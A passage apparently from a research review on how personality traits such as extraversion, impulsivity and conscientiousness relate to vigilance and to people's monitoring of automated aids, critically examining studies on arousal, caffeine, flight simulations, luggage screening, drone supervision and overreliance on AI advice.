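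The broadest search for predictors was W. L. Waag's 1971 doctoral research, which Thackray and Touchstone summarise. Waag gave 478 people 67 measures and a simple visual vigilance task. Nineteen of the measures correlated significantly with the number of signals detected, when about three would be expected by chance. People who did well tended to be quiet and reserved, to like order, and to persist at tedious work, which fits the predictions for both introversion and conscientiousness. But no single measure accounted for more than 4 per cent of the variance, and the strongest predictor was the person's sex.

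The best combination of 12 measures accounted for 16 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because a formula built from the most successful of 67 measures also fits chance patterns in the sample. In an earlier project, in 1960, J. J. McGrath and colleagues tested 54 men over 32 one-hour sessions and found several promising predictors. When they tried these again, only one still worked. It was a test of persistence in which people put a dot inside each of many printed Os as fast as they could.

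### From vigilance tasks to automated aids

Scores on one vigilance task do not always predict scores on another. On the same task, people keep much the same rank within a session and from one session to the next. In one of Mackworth's experiments, those who detected 92 per cent of signals in the first hour averaged 87 per cent over the next three, while those who began at 70 per cent fell below 50. But in a 1960 study that Thackray and Touchstone cite, people who did well on one type of vigilance task did not reliably do well on another. Later researchers found fairly high correlations between tasks, provided the tasks were similar and their signals equally hard to make out.

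The predictors change with the task too. In Weldon and Shingledecker's study, students looked for particular pairs of letters. Some judged whether the two letters on the screen matched, and others compared each pair with a target held in memory. How engaged the students felt beforehand predicted detection in the matching version (*r* = .36) but not significantly in the memory version (.12). Vocabulary predicted detection in the memory version (.29) but not significantly in the matching version (.08). *Predicting Performance, Subjective States And Coping Strategy In A Vigilance Task* likewise reports that the links between traits and results depended on the type of task and, for emotional traits, on whether people watched one, two or four displays. There is therefore little reason to assume that a trait that predicts detection in one of these tasks will also predict it in a cockpit.

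A short sample of the work predicts detection much better than a personality questionnaire does, so an employer choosing watch-keepers would learn more from it. In Peltier and Becker's study, students' accuracy with common targets correlated .67 with their accuracy with rare ones. Weldon and Shingledecker had 462 people take a 12-minute vigilance test and then spend an hour watching a simulated battlefield for small changes to a tank. The short test was the strongest predictor of performance on the longer task. Together with measures of reasoning and coping with stress, it accounted for at least a third of the variance.

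Even a trait that perfectly predicted vigilance might not predict how closely people monitor an automated aid, because the two tasks allow different mistakes. Thackray and Touchstone's screen looked like that of an automated system, but no software checked the altitudes, and the volunteers knew they had to find every change themselves. Someone working with an aid can reasonably leave part of the checking to it, and people may differ in how much they leave, which a vigilance task can't measure.

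The signals also differ. Researchers often make the targets in a vigilance task hard to see, so people miss them even while looking at the screen. A gauge in the red is usually obvious to anyone who looks at it, and operators miss it because they are looking at something else. The visual search tasks resemble the monitoring of automation even less, because every new display calls for a decision. A conscientious person may search each bag thoroughly at a security checkpoint but, on a flight deck, go ten minutes without glancing at an instrument that has always been accurate.

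## Experimental tests of the need-for-stimulation explanation

Introverts are slightly better than extraverts at detecting rare signals, but this alone does not show that extraverts do worse because they lack stimulation. If that is the cause, extra stimulation should reduce the difference, and extraverts whose performance declines should show signs of low arousal. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with vigilance tasks and without an automated aid.

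### Adding stimulation

In *Extraversion-Introversion and Improvement in an Auditory Vigilance Task*, Bakan (1959) added a second task to a dull one. Forty people listened for runs of three different odd digits in an 80-minute recording of digits. These runs came ten times every 16 minutes. In another condition, the same people also listened for the digit 6, which came about ten times as often. They detected more of the runs when they were also listening for sixes, and extraverts gained more from the extra task than introverts did.

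The theory predicts this result, which is striking because a second task could easily have drawn attention away from the first. But arousal isn't the only possible explanation. Someone waiting for a rare run of odd digits can stop listening for a minute and probably miss nothing. A 6 came roughly every ten seconds, which gave people a reason to keep listening. Extraverts also had more room to improve if they were missing more signals to begin with.

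Noise is another way to add stimulation. *The Interactive Effect of Personality, Time of Day, and Caffeine* (Revelle, Humphreys and colleagues, 1980) describes a 1966 experiment by Davies and Hockey in which people searched for targets and crossed them out. Extraverts improved when the noise was louder or the targets were more frequent, while introverts got worse when both increased. Davies and Hockey could fit the scores to an inverted U only by assuming how arousing each condition was for each group.

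Standing, Lynn and Moxness (1990), in *Effects of noise upon introverts and extroverts*, did measure arousal. Noise at 60 decibels, about as loud as conversation, raised physiological activation in introverts but not in extraverts, and only the introverts got worse at a comprehension task. This supports the idea that introverts react more strongly to stimulation. But noise that doesn't arouse extraverts can't improve their monitoring by arousing them, though louder noise might. The study also tested comprehension, which is a poor guide to how well people watch for signals.

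If extraverts need stimulation, company should also help them. In *Exploring The Effects Of Extraversion On Social Facilitation And Vigilance Task Performance* (2018), 39 people did a 24-minute vigilance task alone, with another person present, or with someone monitoring their performance. More extraverted people detected fewer signals and had lower sensitivity. About 13 people per condition were too few to establish whether company narrowed the gap.

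### Physiological signs of arousal

In *Autonomic Differences Between Extraverts and Introverts During Vigilance*, Gange, Geen and Harkins (1979) recorded heart rate and the skin's electrical resistance, which falls as people sweat, in 30 introverts and 30 extraverts. Each person did one of three versions of a visual vigilance task. Introverts detected more signals, and their heart and skin readings fitted Eysenck's theory.

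This is better evidence than detection scores alone, because it links introverts' better detection to bodily differences that the theory predicts. But introverts could differ from extraverts in both detection and bodily readings without one difference causing the other. A stronger test would compare the detection scores of introverts and extraverts whose bodily readings are similar.

*Effects of electrodermal lability and introversion on vigilance decrement* (1979), a second experiment from the same year, examined people whose skin conductance fluctuates often, even when nothing happens, and who are slow to get used to repeated tones. These people kept up their performance on a difficult vigilance task, although performance in general declined, but they were not especially introverted. Introverts started the difficult task at a higher level than extraverts. If extra effort hides low arousal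 at first, introverts and extraverts should instead start at the same level and diverge later.

Extraverts may not feel less aroused than introverts either. *A converging measures test of Eysenck's biologically-based theory of introversion-extraversion*, a dissertation, compared 12 introverts with 12 extraverts after three different doses of caffeine. The two groups differed in how the brainstem responded to sounds and in how fast they reacted. They did not differ in how aroused they felt, as measured by questionnaires that did detect the effects of caffeine and of more demanding tasks. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a modest difference.

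### Decline during a session

*Personality and Physiological Correlates of Performance Decrement on a Monotonous Task* (Thackray, Jones and Touchstone, 1973) is the most detailed study of how extraverts and introverts change during a monotonous task. The American aviation authority published it because automation seemed likely to turn air traffic controllers into monitors, but the task involved no automated aid. Sixty male students saw a number from 1 to 4 on a small display and pressed the matching key. The next number appeared only after they pressed the correct key. They did this for 40 minutes, making more than one key press a second. They had been told to expect 50 minutes so that they would not speed up near the end.

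The students had filled in the Eysenck Personality Inventory beforehand, without being told it was connected to the experiment. Thackray and colleagues compared the 15 most extraverted men with the 15 least extraverted. They made the same comparison for impulsivity and sociability, the two main parts of the extraversion scale. For every four-minute period, they calculated each man's average response time, his number of errors and the standard deviation of his response times, which shows how uneven his pace was.

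The extraverts' response times became steadily more variable, while the variability of the introverts' times stayed about the same. Earlier research had traced such variability mainly to more frequent and longer pauses, which suggest lapses of attention. The extraverts also became slower on average, whereas the introverts slowed, sped up and then slowed again. Errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

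Impulsive men showed the same growing unevenness as extraverts, and less impulsive men did not. Very sociable and less sociable men did not differ in this way. Impulsivity and sociability were almost unrelated in the sample (*r* = .03), so the two comparisons could separate their effects. If sociability had caused the extraverts' lapses, the comparison by sociability should have shown it, because sociability correlated more strongly with the overall extraversion score (.75) than impulsivity did (.52).

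The evidence for impulsivity is still weak. The result only just reached significance, and Thackray and colleagues did not directly test whether impulsivity mattered more than sociability. Their analysis also assumed that any two of a man's ten scores were equally correlated, but scores from neighbouring periods are usually more alike than scores from opposite ends of a session. Ignoring this can make a weak result look significant. Thackray and Touchstone's later radar experiment gave similarly weak evidence for impulsivity.

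The pattern fits low arousal, but the study doesn't establish that low arousal was the cause. Thackray and colleagues found that the men's heart rates became more variable during the session. From the fourth period on, men with more variable heart rates also had more variable response times. The researchers took this as a possible sign of declining attention. But they reported the heart data for all 60 men together, so it is unclear whether extraverts' heart rates changed differently from introverts'.

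Smulders and Meijer tried to detect low arousal from response times alone. Earlier experiments had shown that lack of sleep slows people down most when a signal is hard to make out. If extraverts are under-aroused, they should have particular trouble with unclear signals, especially late in a session, when people no longer make the extra effort that hides the problem. In their arrow task, extraverts appeared to slow down more than introverts during the session, but the overall difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = .057). The difference was significant only in the slowest responses to unclear arrows, where the theory predicted it.

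That result depends on a small subset of 43 people's responses. Another part of the experiment, which resembles monitoring more closely, varied when the arrow appeared. On some trials it appeared exactly one second after a cue, and on others after an unpredictable wait of 0.5 to 11.5 seconds. The unpredictable waits slowed people down more and more as the session went on, but they affected introverts and extraverts about equally. The extraverts therefore had trouble with reading unclear signals, not with staying ready for signals that could come at any time.

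Smulders and Meijer acknowledge that their measure of arousal is indirect and suggest recording brain activity during the same task. Other evidence links arousal to how well people detect unclear signals. Revelle's *Personality, motivation, and performance* cites experiments by Matthews and colleagues in which people looked for targets among items that appeared once a second. When the items were degraded, people who reported low arousal got worse within 12 minutes, but people who reported high arousal did not. When the items were clear, performance didn't decline.

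### Loss of sleep

Keeping people awake lowers their arousal, so it should harm extraverts more, because their arousal is already lower. *The trait of Introversion-Extraversion predicts vulnerability to sleep deprivation* reported this effect in military volunteers who stayed awake for three nights, but only on the first night.

Twelve of the volunteers took caffeine every two hours during the night. The link with extraversion remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment does not test whether caffeine brings extraverts up to the level of introverts. Gregariousness and activity level were the parts of extraversion that best predicted the decline, which conflicts with Thackray and colleagues' finding that sociability did not matter. The personality inventory used with the military volunteers places impulsivity outside extraversion, so the analysis of extraversion could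 not show whether impulsivity would have predicted the decline better.

The inverted U also implies that sleep loss could help introverts if a task is exciting enough to over-arouse them. Revelle and colleagues describe an experiment by Corcoran in which people had to trace a complicated path round the holes in a fast-spinning drum, with a blast of very loud noise for every error. As they lost more sleep, extraverts got worse at the task and introverts got better. This is hard to explain if extraverts are just worse at coping with tiredness. But the result is weak evidence about quiet control rooms, since Corcoran chose the task because it was stressful.

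### Caffeine and the time of day

If extraverts are under-aroused, caffeine should help them more than it helps introverts. Revelle and colleagues cite a 1972 experiment by Keister and McLaughlin in which caffeine reduced extraverts' usual decline in performance on a vigilance task.

In *Effects of caffeine on vigilance performance in introvert and extraovert noncoffee drinkers*, Amir, Alshibani and colleagues (2001) gave 47 introverted and 43 extraverted women coffee containing about 140 milligrams of caffeine in one session and a caffeine-free substitute in another. None of the women normally drank coffee, which makes it less likely that the caffeine merely relieved withdrawal. Caffeine raised sensitivity on a computerised vigilance task in both groups. The introverts and extraverts did not differ significantly in performance or in how much caffeine helped them.

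One version of the arousal theory, in which arousal steadily improves people's readiness to detect signals, can explain why caffeine helped both introverts and extraverts. Anderson found such an effect when she gave 100 people five different doses of caffeine. Performance on a simple task, crossing out a given letter, rose steadily with the dose, however impulsive people were. But this version also predicts that introverts will do better than extraverts without caffeine, and Amir and colleagues found no significant advantage for introverts.

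Caffeine had more complicated effects in a series of experiments by Revelle's group, most of which used timed tests of verbal reasoning. Their 1987 review reports that less impulsive students who took a placebo in the morning outscored more impulsive ones by about 0.45 standard deviations. With caffeine, the more impulsive students led by 0.36. Sociability showed no such consistent pattern, so the choice of questionnaire mattered. In one experiment, caffeine affected introverts and extraverts differently when the researchers classified them with Eysenck's older inventory, but not when they used his later questionnaire, which has few items on impulsivity.

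In the evening, caffeine tended to help the less impulsive students and hinder the more impulsive ones. Revelle's group concluded that impulsive people reach their daily peak of arousal later, rather than being permanently under-aroused. In *Impulsivity and Time of Day*, Anderson and Revelle (1994) tested this idea with a task that depended more on sustained attention. They gave 129 students caffeine or a placebo at 9 a.m. or 7.30 p.m., then showed them four lists of 24 or 80 words, one word every 2.7 seconds. After each list, the students tried to recognise the last 20 words. Earlier research suggested that people do worse after long lists because their attention lapses as the words go by.

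Among students who took the placebo in the morning, the more impulsive ones recognised slightly fewer words from the long and later lists (*r* = −.25). In the evening they recognised slightly more (*r* = .12). Caffeine reversed the sign of the correlation in both sessions, to .17 in the morning and −.24 in the evening. If impulsive people always had low arousal, or always lost it faster than others, the more impulsive students on the placebo should have done worse at both times of day.

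None of these four correlations is significant by itself, because each comes from only about 30 students. The combined pattern is significant, but only just. Average scores were also high, about 18 to 19 out of 20, which left little room for differences between people. In Revelle's reaction-time experiments, however, the pattern was similar. Impulsive people slowed down more than others in the morning and less in the evening.

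In the 1980 experiments, caffeine's effects on more and less impulsive people reversed between morning and evening on the first day, then reversed again on the second evening. A stable daily rhythm should have produced the same result on both evenings. Revelle and colleagues also found that stage of practice affected the results, so arousal at a given hour may depend partly on how familiar the situation is.

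If time of day matters, it could explain why extraversion is so weakly related to vigilance. Anderson and Revelle note that the correlation between extraversion and the decline in detection was just .05 in Koelega's meta-analysis. They argue that researchers measured extraversion when they should have measured impulsivity, and rarely recorded the time of day. If an experiment mixed morning and evening sessions, opposite effects could cancel out. A 1960 study by Colquhoun found that introverts were better at vigilance in the morning and extraverts in the afternoon, but Koelega criticised its methods and concluded that time of day did not matter.

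### Measuring the need for stimulation

Revelle and colleagues pointed out in 1980 that people might seek stimulation because their resting arousal is low or because they like to be highly aroused. On a scale from 0 to 10, two people who both rest at 4 need different amounts of stimulation if one is most comfortable at 5 and the other at 8. Anderson and Revelle wrote in 1994 that researchers had hardly investigated preferred arousal, and that impulsive people might prefer a different level from others. Experiments on caffeine, sleep and heart rate therefore leave part of the original explanation untested.

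In *Extraversion and Preferred Level of Sensory Stimulation*, Ludvigh asked 120 male students to choose the levels of sound and light they liked, both at rest and during a task. More extraverted men chose higher levels. This measured the need for stimulation directly, but the hypothesis was about what people prefer, not how well they detect signals.

Davies, Hockey and Taylor came closer in 1969 by giving people control of the sound during a vigilance task. Hockey reports in *Individual differences in performance changes due to loud noise* that extraverts chose more varied noise and introverts turned it off more often. In a similar experiment by P. Norris at Durham, extraverts kept steady background noise louder than introverts did throughout a 30-minute session. Hockey wrote that extraverts might need more outside stimulation to stay aroused, or introverts might be better at controlling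 its effects, but that it was not yet clear which.

Liking the noise did not necessarily make people better at the task. *Stimulation, temperament differences and vigilance performance* (1969) reports one comparison in which people were about equally likely to detect fewer signals in the second half of the session whether or not they heard varied sound. That comparison combined people of all personalities. One analysis of personality in the same paper included only seven extraverts and seven introverts, far too few to establish that the need for stimulation explains a difference in detection.

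No experiment appears to have measured each person's need for stimulation and shown that it accounts for the link between extraversion and detection, with or without an automated aid. Caffeine and noise could have quite different effects when an operator uses an automated aid, because the operator usually has several things to do. A report from Wageningen Food & Biobased Research describes an experiment that compared 35 civil pilots on simple attention tests and on a simulation of several flight tasks at once, because it was unclear whether caffeine's familiar benefits on simple tests extend to more realistic work.

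Hockey's own experiments suggest one way stimulation could reduce monitoring. He found that noise makes people, mainly extraverts, concentrate on the most important part of a complex task and neglect the rest. If an extraverted pilot treats steering as the main job and monitoring a dependable automated system as a minor one, background noise could make the pilot more alert but less likely to check the system.

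## Laboratory experiments with automated aids

The most direct evidence on personality and monitoring comes from experiments in which people have to catch an automated aid's mistakes. Only a handful have included extraversion, conscientiousness or sensation-seeking, and they differ in how they measured good monitoring. Some researchers counted the faults that people found after the aid had missed them. Others counted how often people overruled the aid, or scored people's overall performance on a job that also included other tasks.

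### Flight simulations

Singh and his co-authors gave 24 people without pilot training much the same tasks that Parasuraman and colleagues, in a study reported the same year, gave 40 volunteers in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to find any it missed. The researchers compared each person's detection rate with their extraversion score on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, their complacency potential score on the 1993 scale, and how energetic they felt, as measured by an adjective checklist.

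Extraversion was unrelated to detection. The inventory was Eysenck's older one, which includes impulsivity, so the omission of that trait can't explain the result. But in a group of 24, a correlation must reach about .40 to be significant, and nothing in the research on vigilance suggests that extraversion has so strong an effect.

The correlation of −.42 between complacency potential and detection applies only to the people with high complacency scores, who numbered fewer than 24. If the researchers divided the volunteers at the median, there were 12 high scorers. With a group that small, a correlation must reach about .58 to be statistically significant, so −.42 could easily be due to chance.

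When the automated system's reliability stayed constant, energetic people detected more failures than less energetic people early in the session. Arousal may therefore play a role in monitoring, but the result doesn't support the idea that extraverts monitor badly because they are under-aroused, since extraversion and energy were not significantly related in this group. The timing also fits that idea poorly, because if effort hides low arousal at the start of a session, energetic people should pull ahead later rather than at the beginning.

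Prinzel, DeVries, Freeman and Mikulka ran a larger experiment for NASA in 2001, which Gawron summarises. Forty students did the same three tasks in two 40-minute sessions, a day apart. The researchers measured proneness to boredom, which resembles one part of sensation-seeking, and everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts. Students in the upper half on complacency potential monitored the automated system less well than those in the lower half and were more prone to boredom.

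They also steered worse, which makes the result hard to interpret. If complacent people trust the automation and turn their attention to the manual work, they should steer at least as well as everyone else. People who do badly at both may just be less attentive, less skilled or less interested in the experiment. The questionnaires also overlapped heavily. Complacency potential correlated .71 with everyday lapses and .60 with boredom proneness, while lapses and boredom proneness correlated .72. A study of only 40 students can hardly separate an attitude towards automation from boredom or absent-mindedness.

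Yuan, Han and Sun (2025), in *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*, tested all the Big Five traits with an open-source program that combines several tasks in a similar way. Among their 48 volunteers, people low in conscientiousness, high in openness and low in agreeableness were more likely to show complacency. Extraversion and neuroticism made no significant difference.

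The strength of this evidence about monitoring depends on how the researchers scored complacency. They collected answers to a complacency questionnaire, measures of task performance and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. If less conscientious people missed more failures, that would be direct evidence that they monitor less closely, whereas higher questionnaire scores alone would show only that people who describe themselves as careless say the same about how they use machines. The abstract, in the *Journal of the Society for Information Display*, gives one conclusion about each trait without separating these measures.

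The abstract also mentions no adjustment for testing five traits. If none of the five had any effect and the traits were independent, at least one would appear significant on a given measure in about 23 per cent of experiments, and at least three would in about one experiment in 900. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result if the researchers chose a single complacency score in advance. Chance is a more plausible explanation if they could look for each trait's effect in the questionnaire, the performance scores and the brain recordings.

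Conscientiousness played a less direct role in *The effect of complacency potential on human operators' monitoring behavior in aviation* (2011). It changed the relationship between how people monitored and how they handled manual control. This doesn't mean that conscientious people monitored more, since they may have monitored as much as others but let it interfere less, or more, with the manual work.

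The most relevant evidence on sensation-seeking comes from *Safety-Critical Personality Aspects in Human-Machine Teams of Aviation* (2016), in which Eschen, Keye-Ehing and Gayraud tested 156 applicants for aviation careers. They used a simulation of future work in which pilots and air traffic controllers would deal less with each other and more with machines. Applicants who scored higher on sensation-seeking, or on spontaneous and disinhibited behaviour, tended to perform worse.

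Applicants have a reason to describe themselves as cautious, which could distort their questionnaire scores. This is less of a concern because Eschen and colleagues also found a link between performance in the simulation and objective tests of risk-taking. But performance depends on more than checking the automation, so a sensation-seeker who monitors it closely can still do badly by acting too hastily.

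In the same experiment, Brady and colleagues also found that applicants who were more open to new activities were slower and less accurate. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that people high in openness were more complacent. Brady and colleagues suggest that open people may prefer to reflect, which could interfere with sustained attention. A taste for novelty would also explain this result, and would connect openness with sensation-seeking. However, in Thackray and Touchstone's radar task, which had no automated aid, the people with more taste for new experiences were the ones who kept up their speed.

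### Screening luggage with an automatic detector

Drzakowski studied how people respond to an aid's advice in a task modelled on airport security. She gave 253 students 20 minutes to examine X-ray images of suitcases from a set of 120. About 30 per cent of the bags contained a gun or a knife, and the students had to decide whether to search or clear each bag. An automatic detector could scan the bag and recommend one or the other. Some students had a detector that was right 85 per cent of the time, while others had one that was right 65 per cent of the time and often broke down.

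At first Drzakowski let the students choose when to use the detector, but they used it so rarely that there was little monitoring to study. For the remaining 124 students, she made it scan every bag. Among the 129 who had a choice, neither conscientiousness (*r* = .03) nor extraversion (*r* = .02) predicted how often they used it. Students who liked the detector used it much more (*r* = .61), but she did not ask how much they liked it until after the task, so using it often may have made them like it.

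For the 124 students who had to use the detector, she calculated the share of bags on which they disagreed with it and the share of its wrong recommendations that they overruled. Conscientiousness correlated .08 with the first measure and .03 with the second, and extraversion correlated −.03 and .04. None of these correlations was close to significance, though a true correlation of about .2 can't be ruled out with a group of this size. The 1993 complacency scale predicted disagreement no better (.00 and −.06).

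The personality questionnaires are unlikely to be the problem. Their internal consistency, or how closely answers to the items in each questionnaire correlate, was .83 for conscientiousness and .85 for extraversion, out of a maximum of 1. Disagreement is a more doubtful measure.

One difficulty is that the students could hardly avoid checking. The detector took five seconds to scan each bag, while the image stayed on the screen. Drzakowski points out that students had little to do in that time but look at the image and form an opinion. Someone who got through all 120 bags would have spent ten of the 20 minutes this way. Whether students then disagreed with the detector depended largely on how well they could recognise a weapon and how much they trusted their own judgement. In the flight simulations, people had to take their attention off the steering to look at a gauge, so differences in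 willingness to check were more likely to affect the results.

The scoring also allowed students to disagree without checking. They gained 100 points for searching a bag with a weapon in it and lost 25 for searching a harmless one. They gained 25 points for clearing a harmless bag and lost 100 for clearing one with a weapon. If *p* is the probability that a bag contains a weapon, the average result is

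100*p* − 25(1 − *p*) for searching it, and 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for clearing it.

Searching is the better choice whenever *p* is above .20. Since 30 per cent of the bags held weapons, a student who ignored both the image and the detector would have gained an average of 12.5 points by searching every bag and lost an average of 12.5 by clearing every bag. A student who searched every bag would have overruled the detector each time it missed a weapon, and so earned credit for correct disagreements without looking at either the image or the detector. Drzakowski suspects that some students searched too many bags because airline security was in the news.

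Following the detector was a better strategy than searching every bag, but for students with the worse detector the gain was small. If that detector was equally accurate for bags with and without weapons, a bag it cleared still had a 19 per cent chance of containing a weapon. That was just below the point at which searching was worthwhile, so these students lost almost nothing by searching it. With the better detector, the chance was 7 per cent, and searching was clearly a mistake unless the student saw something suspicious.

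Mixing the two detectors also tends to push the correlation between disagreements and any trait towards zero. A student with perfect judgement would disagree with the better detector on 15 per cent of bags and with the worse one on 35 per cent of those for which it gave a recommendation. The total number of disagreements therefore depended partly on which detector the student happened to get, which has nothing to do with personality.

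Disagreement did vary with trust. Students who trusted the detector more after the task had disagreed with it less (β = −.54) and overruled fewer of its errors (β = −.36). But people probably report less trust in a machine after overruling it for 20 minutes, and a less accurate detector would give students reason both to disagree with it more and to trust it less. Trust before the task did not significantly predict either measure (β = −.12 and −.15).

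Drzakowski suggests that the task and the students' motivation may explain why she found no effect of personality. The 20-minute task may have been too short, she argues, because experiments on vigilance and automation often last for hours. This is a plausible explanation for extraversion, since boredom may take time to build up, but it is less convincing for conscientiousness. Conscientious people should check more from the first minute, and Rose and colleagues found a link between conscientiousness and false alarms in a 12-minute vigilance task.

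She could have tested the explanation with her own data. She found that the correlation between complacency potential and total disagreements grew in the second half of the session. Comparing the two halves for extraversion as well would show whether introverts and extraverts were beginning to differ.

Motivation is a better explanation for the result on conscientiousness. Drzakowski offered $50 to the top scorer in each condition, and the students may have felt strongly about not letting a weapon through. If everyone is trying hard, people who usually try hard have no advantage. The scoring also gave students little reason to rush, because working for the full 20 minutes lost them 200 points in time penalties, the same as the difference between finding one weapon and missing it. But airport security officers presumably care at least as much about weapons, and among the officers Biggs and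 colleagues tested, the more conscientious ones tended to miss fewer targets.

Drzakowski also suggests that the task may have been stimulating enough to keep extraverts from doing worse. Participants had to make a decision about each bag, with a clock running and a score on the screen. This explanation fits the arousal theory, but she had used the same theory to predict that introverts would do better at this task. If a new picture every few seconds removes the introverts' advantage, they should also have no advantage in most jobs where people use an automated aid while doing something else.

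### Supervising drones and other unmanned vehicles

Students in the X-ray task did one job at a time. People who supervise unmanned vehicles often have several at once, and researchers have simulated this work to test whether the effect of personality depends on how busy a person is.

In *Individual Differences In Response To Automation*, Szalma and Taylor (2011) asked 161 students to look for threats in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. The students watched either two or four displays, with an aid that was right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied how well the aid's help matched changes in the demands of the task.

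Task demand had the largest effect on the results. The effects of personality usually depended on at least one feature of the task or the aid. Neuroticism was related to worse performance in only some conditions. All of the Big Five were related to at least one measure of workload or stress. Neurotic people generally reported more workload and stress, while people high in the other traits generally reported less.

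The relationship between extraversion and feelings such as worry and frustration changed direction between conditions. Two researchers who each used a different one of those conditions could have reached opposite conclusions about whether extraverts cope better with automation. This may explain some of the disagreement between small experiments. The change in direction doesn't show that extraverts monitor well in one setting and badly in another, because a worried operator can still catch every threat.

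There are also statistical reasons for caution. Five traits, three features of the task and many measures of performance, workload and stress can be combined in dozens of ways, and a few combinations will look important by chance. Comparing correlations between conditions also takes more people than measuring a single correlation. If about 80 students watched two displays and 80 watched four, a trait's correlations in the two groups would have to differ by about .3 before the difference was significant, and few correlations between personality and monitoring are themselves that large.

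In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) also varied task demand, using a simulation where one person controlled several drones. The two main jobs were analysing surveillance images and authorising the release of weapons, both with automated help. Other tasks interrupted these jobs either rarely or often. Lin measured participants' accuracy, their reliance on the automation and how much of the work they neglected.

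More conscientious people felt more engaged and performed better when demand was high. In the weapons task, the links between conscientiousness and both reliance and neglect also depended on demand. These results suggest that conscientiousness might matter less in jobs where almost anyone can keep up because there is little to do, and more in jobs with frequent interruptions, where persistent, organized people may be less likely to neglect the automated part of their work.

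Neglect is a particularly useful measure because it is closer to complacency than accuracy is. Misreading an image is a different mistake from never looking at it. Reliance is harder to interpret, since following a correct recommendation is good practice. A conscientious operator might rely on the automation more to free time for other tasks, or less to check everything personally.

In Lin's study, people who played more video games were less distressed and performed better. Men and women also differed in stress and performance, but not significantly after Lin adjusted for gaming. A trait could likewise appear to predict performance because people who have it tend to have more relevant practice.

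Drone operators sometimes face high demand, but they may also wait for hours while the vehicles fly themselves. A need for stimulation should do the most harm during these long waits. Brady and colleagues cite research by Cummings and colleagues (2016) that linked proneness to boredom with vigilance, attention and performance. The sessions in Drzakowski's and Prinzel's experiments, at 20 and 40 minutes, were too short to represent such a shift well.

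### Advice from AI programs

People who use AI advice usually see a recommendation and decide whether to accept it. Researchers call accepting a wrong recommendation overreliance. Overreliance is close to the second half of the definition of complacency, missing the aid's failures, but it doesn't show whether the person checked the recommendation.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. People could work out the right medicine from each alien's symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. Some people saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation before they decided, and others saw it after making an initial choice. The rest either got a mix of both kinds of help and some unaided puzzles, or had no help at all.

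This task has an important advantage over the X-ray images because people could always detect a wrong recommendation by working through the rules. Success therefore depended less on eyesight and more on effort, though it still depended partly on skill. Someone who checks carefully but misapplies a rule can still agree with the AI's mistake.

In two experiments, with 159 and 316 people, Swaroop and colleagues could predict how much someone would overrely in the second half of the session from how much that person had done so in the first. They take this as evidence of an underlying trait. The evidence is limited to one task and about 20 minutes, so the stable difference could also come from skill at puzzles or interest in the study. Still, the results show that differences in how much people relied on bad advice were not just random.

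Among people who received a mixture of types of help, those who overrelied less were more accurate than either people without AI or the AI alone. Those who overrelied more did not reach this level of accuracy and worked faster on average, which is consistent with skipping some of the checking.

But the Big Five traits accounted for little of this difference. Swaroop and colleagues describe their correlations with overreliance as "marginal", and need for cognition, a liking for mental effort, did not predict it any better. If three-quarters of the 316 people received advice, a correlation of about .13 would have been just large enough to be significant, and it would account for less than 2 per cent of the variance.

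Time pressure also changed how people used the advice. In the larger experiment, people under time pressure overrelied more on recommendations that came before their own decision. In the smaller one, the researchers switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks, and people who had worked under pressure behaved much the same after it was switched off. Part of what looks like a stable personal tendency may therefore be a habit people pick up from how the task begins.

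Researchers studying generative AI also need to separate dependence from poor checking. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Creativity Encounters Algorithms*, study whether personality predicts which design students adopt AI tools and come to depend on them. How often students use a tool doesn't show how carefully they check its output, since a student who uses one for every project may still inspect each result closely. Drzakowski's experiment illustrates why use and checking need separate measures. In the version where students could choose, many hardly used the detector, so she could not study how they checked it.

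### Why the results differ

The results differ most clearly for conscientiousness. It was related to complacency in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues and to performance under high demand in Lin's, but not to disagreement in Drzakowski's. Competition for attention is the simplest explanation, because Yuan's and Lin's volunteers had several things to do, while Drzakowski's students had only the next bag to attend to. Parasuraman and colleagues had already found that people catch an automatic system's failures very efficiently when they have nothing else to do, which leaves little room for personality to make a difference.

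Lin's experiment supports this explanation best because the same simulation was more demanding for some people than for others. Comparing Yuan's experiment with Drzakowski's provides much weaker evidence because the two also differ in their questionnaires, measures of complacency and sample sizes, any of which could explain the contrast.

How often the aid fails may also matter. Drzakowski's detectors were wrong about 15 or 35 per cent of the time, often enough to give even a careless person a reason to keep checking. When an autopilot almost never fails, nothing during the shift encourages people to check it, so checking depends more on their own standards. A difference between conscientious and careless people might appear only with an aid that reliable.

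When an automated aid rarely fails, people are more likely to become complacent, but the detection rate is a coarse measure of how closely they monitor it. More frequent failures would give a finer measure but may keep everyone alert. Counting how often people look at a gauge would avoid this trade-off.

An imprecise score also hides real relationships. Psychologists describe the precision of a score by its reliability, the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between people instead of luck. The correlation that a researcher can expect to find is

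true correlation × √(reliability of the trait score × reliability of the monitoring score).

Suppose conscientiousness truly correlates .30 with monitoring, the questionnaire's reliability is .83, as in Drzakowski's study, and the monitoring score's reliability is .50. The expected observed correlation is about .19. A weak result can therefore mean that the trait matters little or that the experiment measured monitoring badly. Bad measurement is a less likely explanation for the small correlations in Swaroop and colleagues' study, because the two halves of their sessions were consistent.

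The results for extraversion are more consistent. Singh found no relationship with the detection of failures, Drzakowski found none with disagreement, and Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in complacency. These experiments used different tasks, and Singh's older questionnaire defined extraversion differently from Drzakowski's. Introverts' slight advantage in vigilance tasks may disappear when people have more to do, which would be consistent with arousal theory, or these experiments may have missed it. If the true correlation between extraversion and monitoring were −.15 in all three experiments, all three would still fail to find a significant effect nearly half the time.

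## Drivers using automated vehicles

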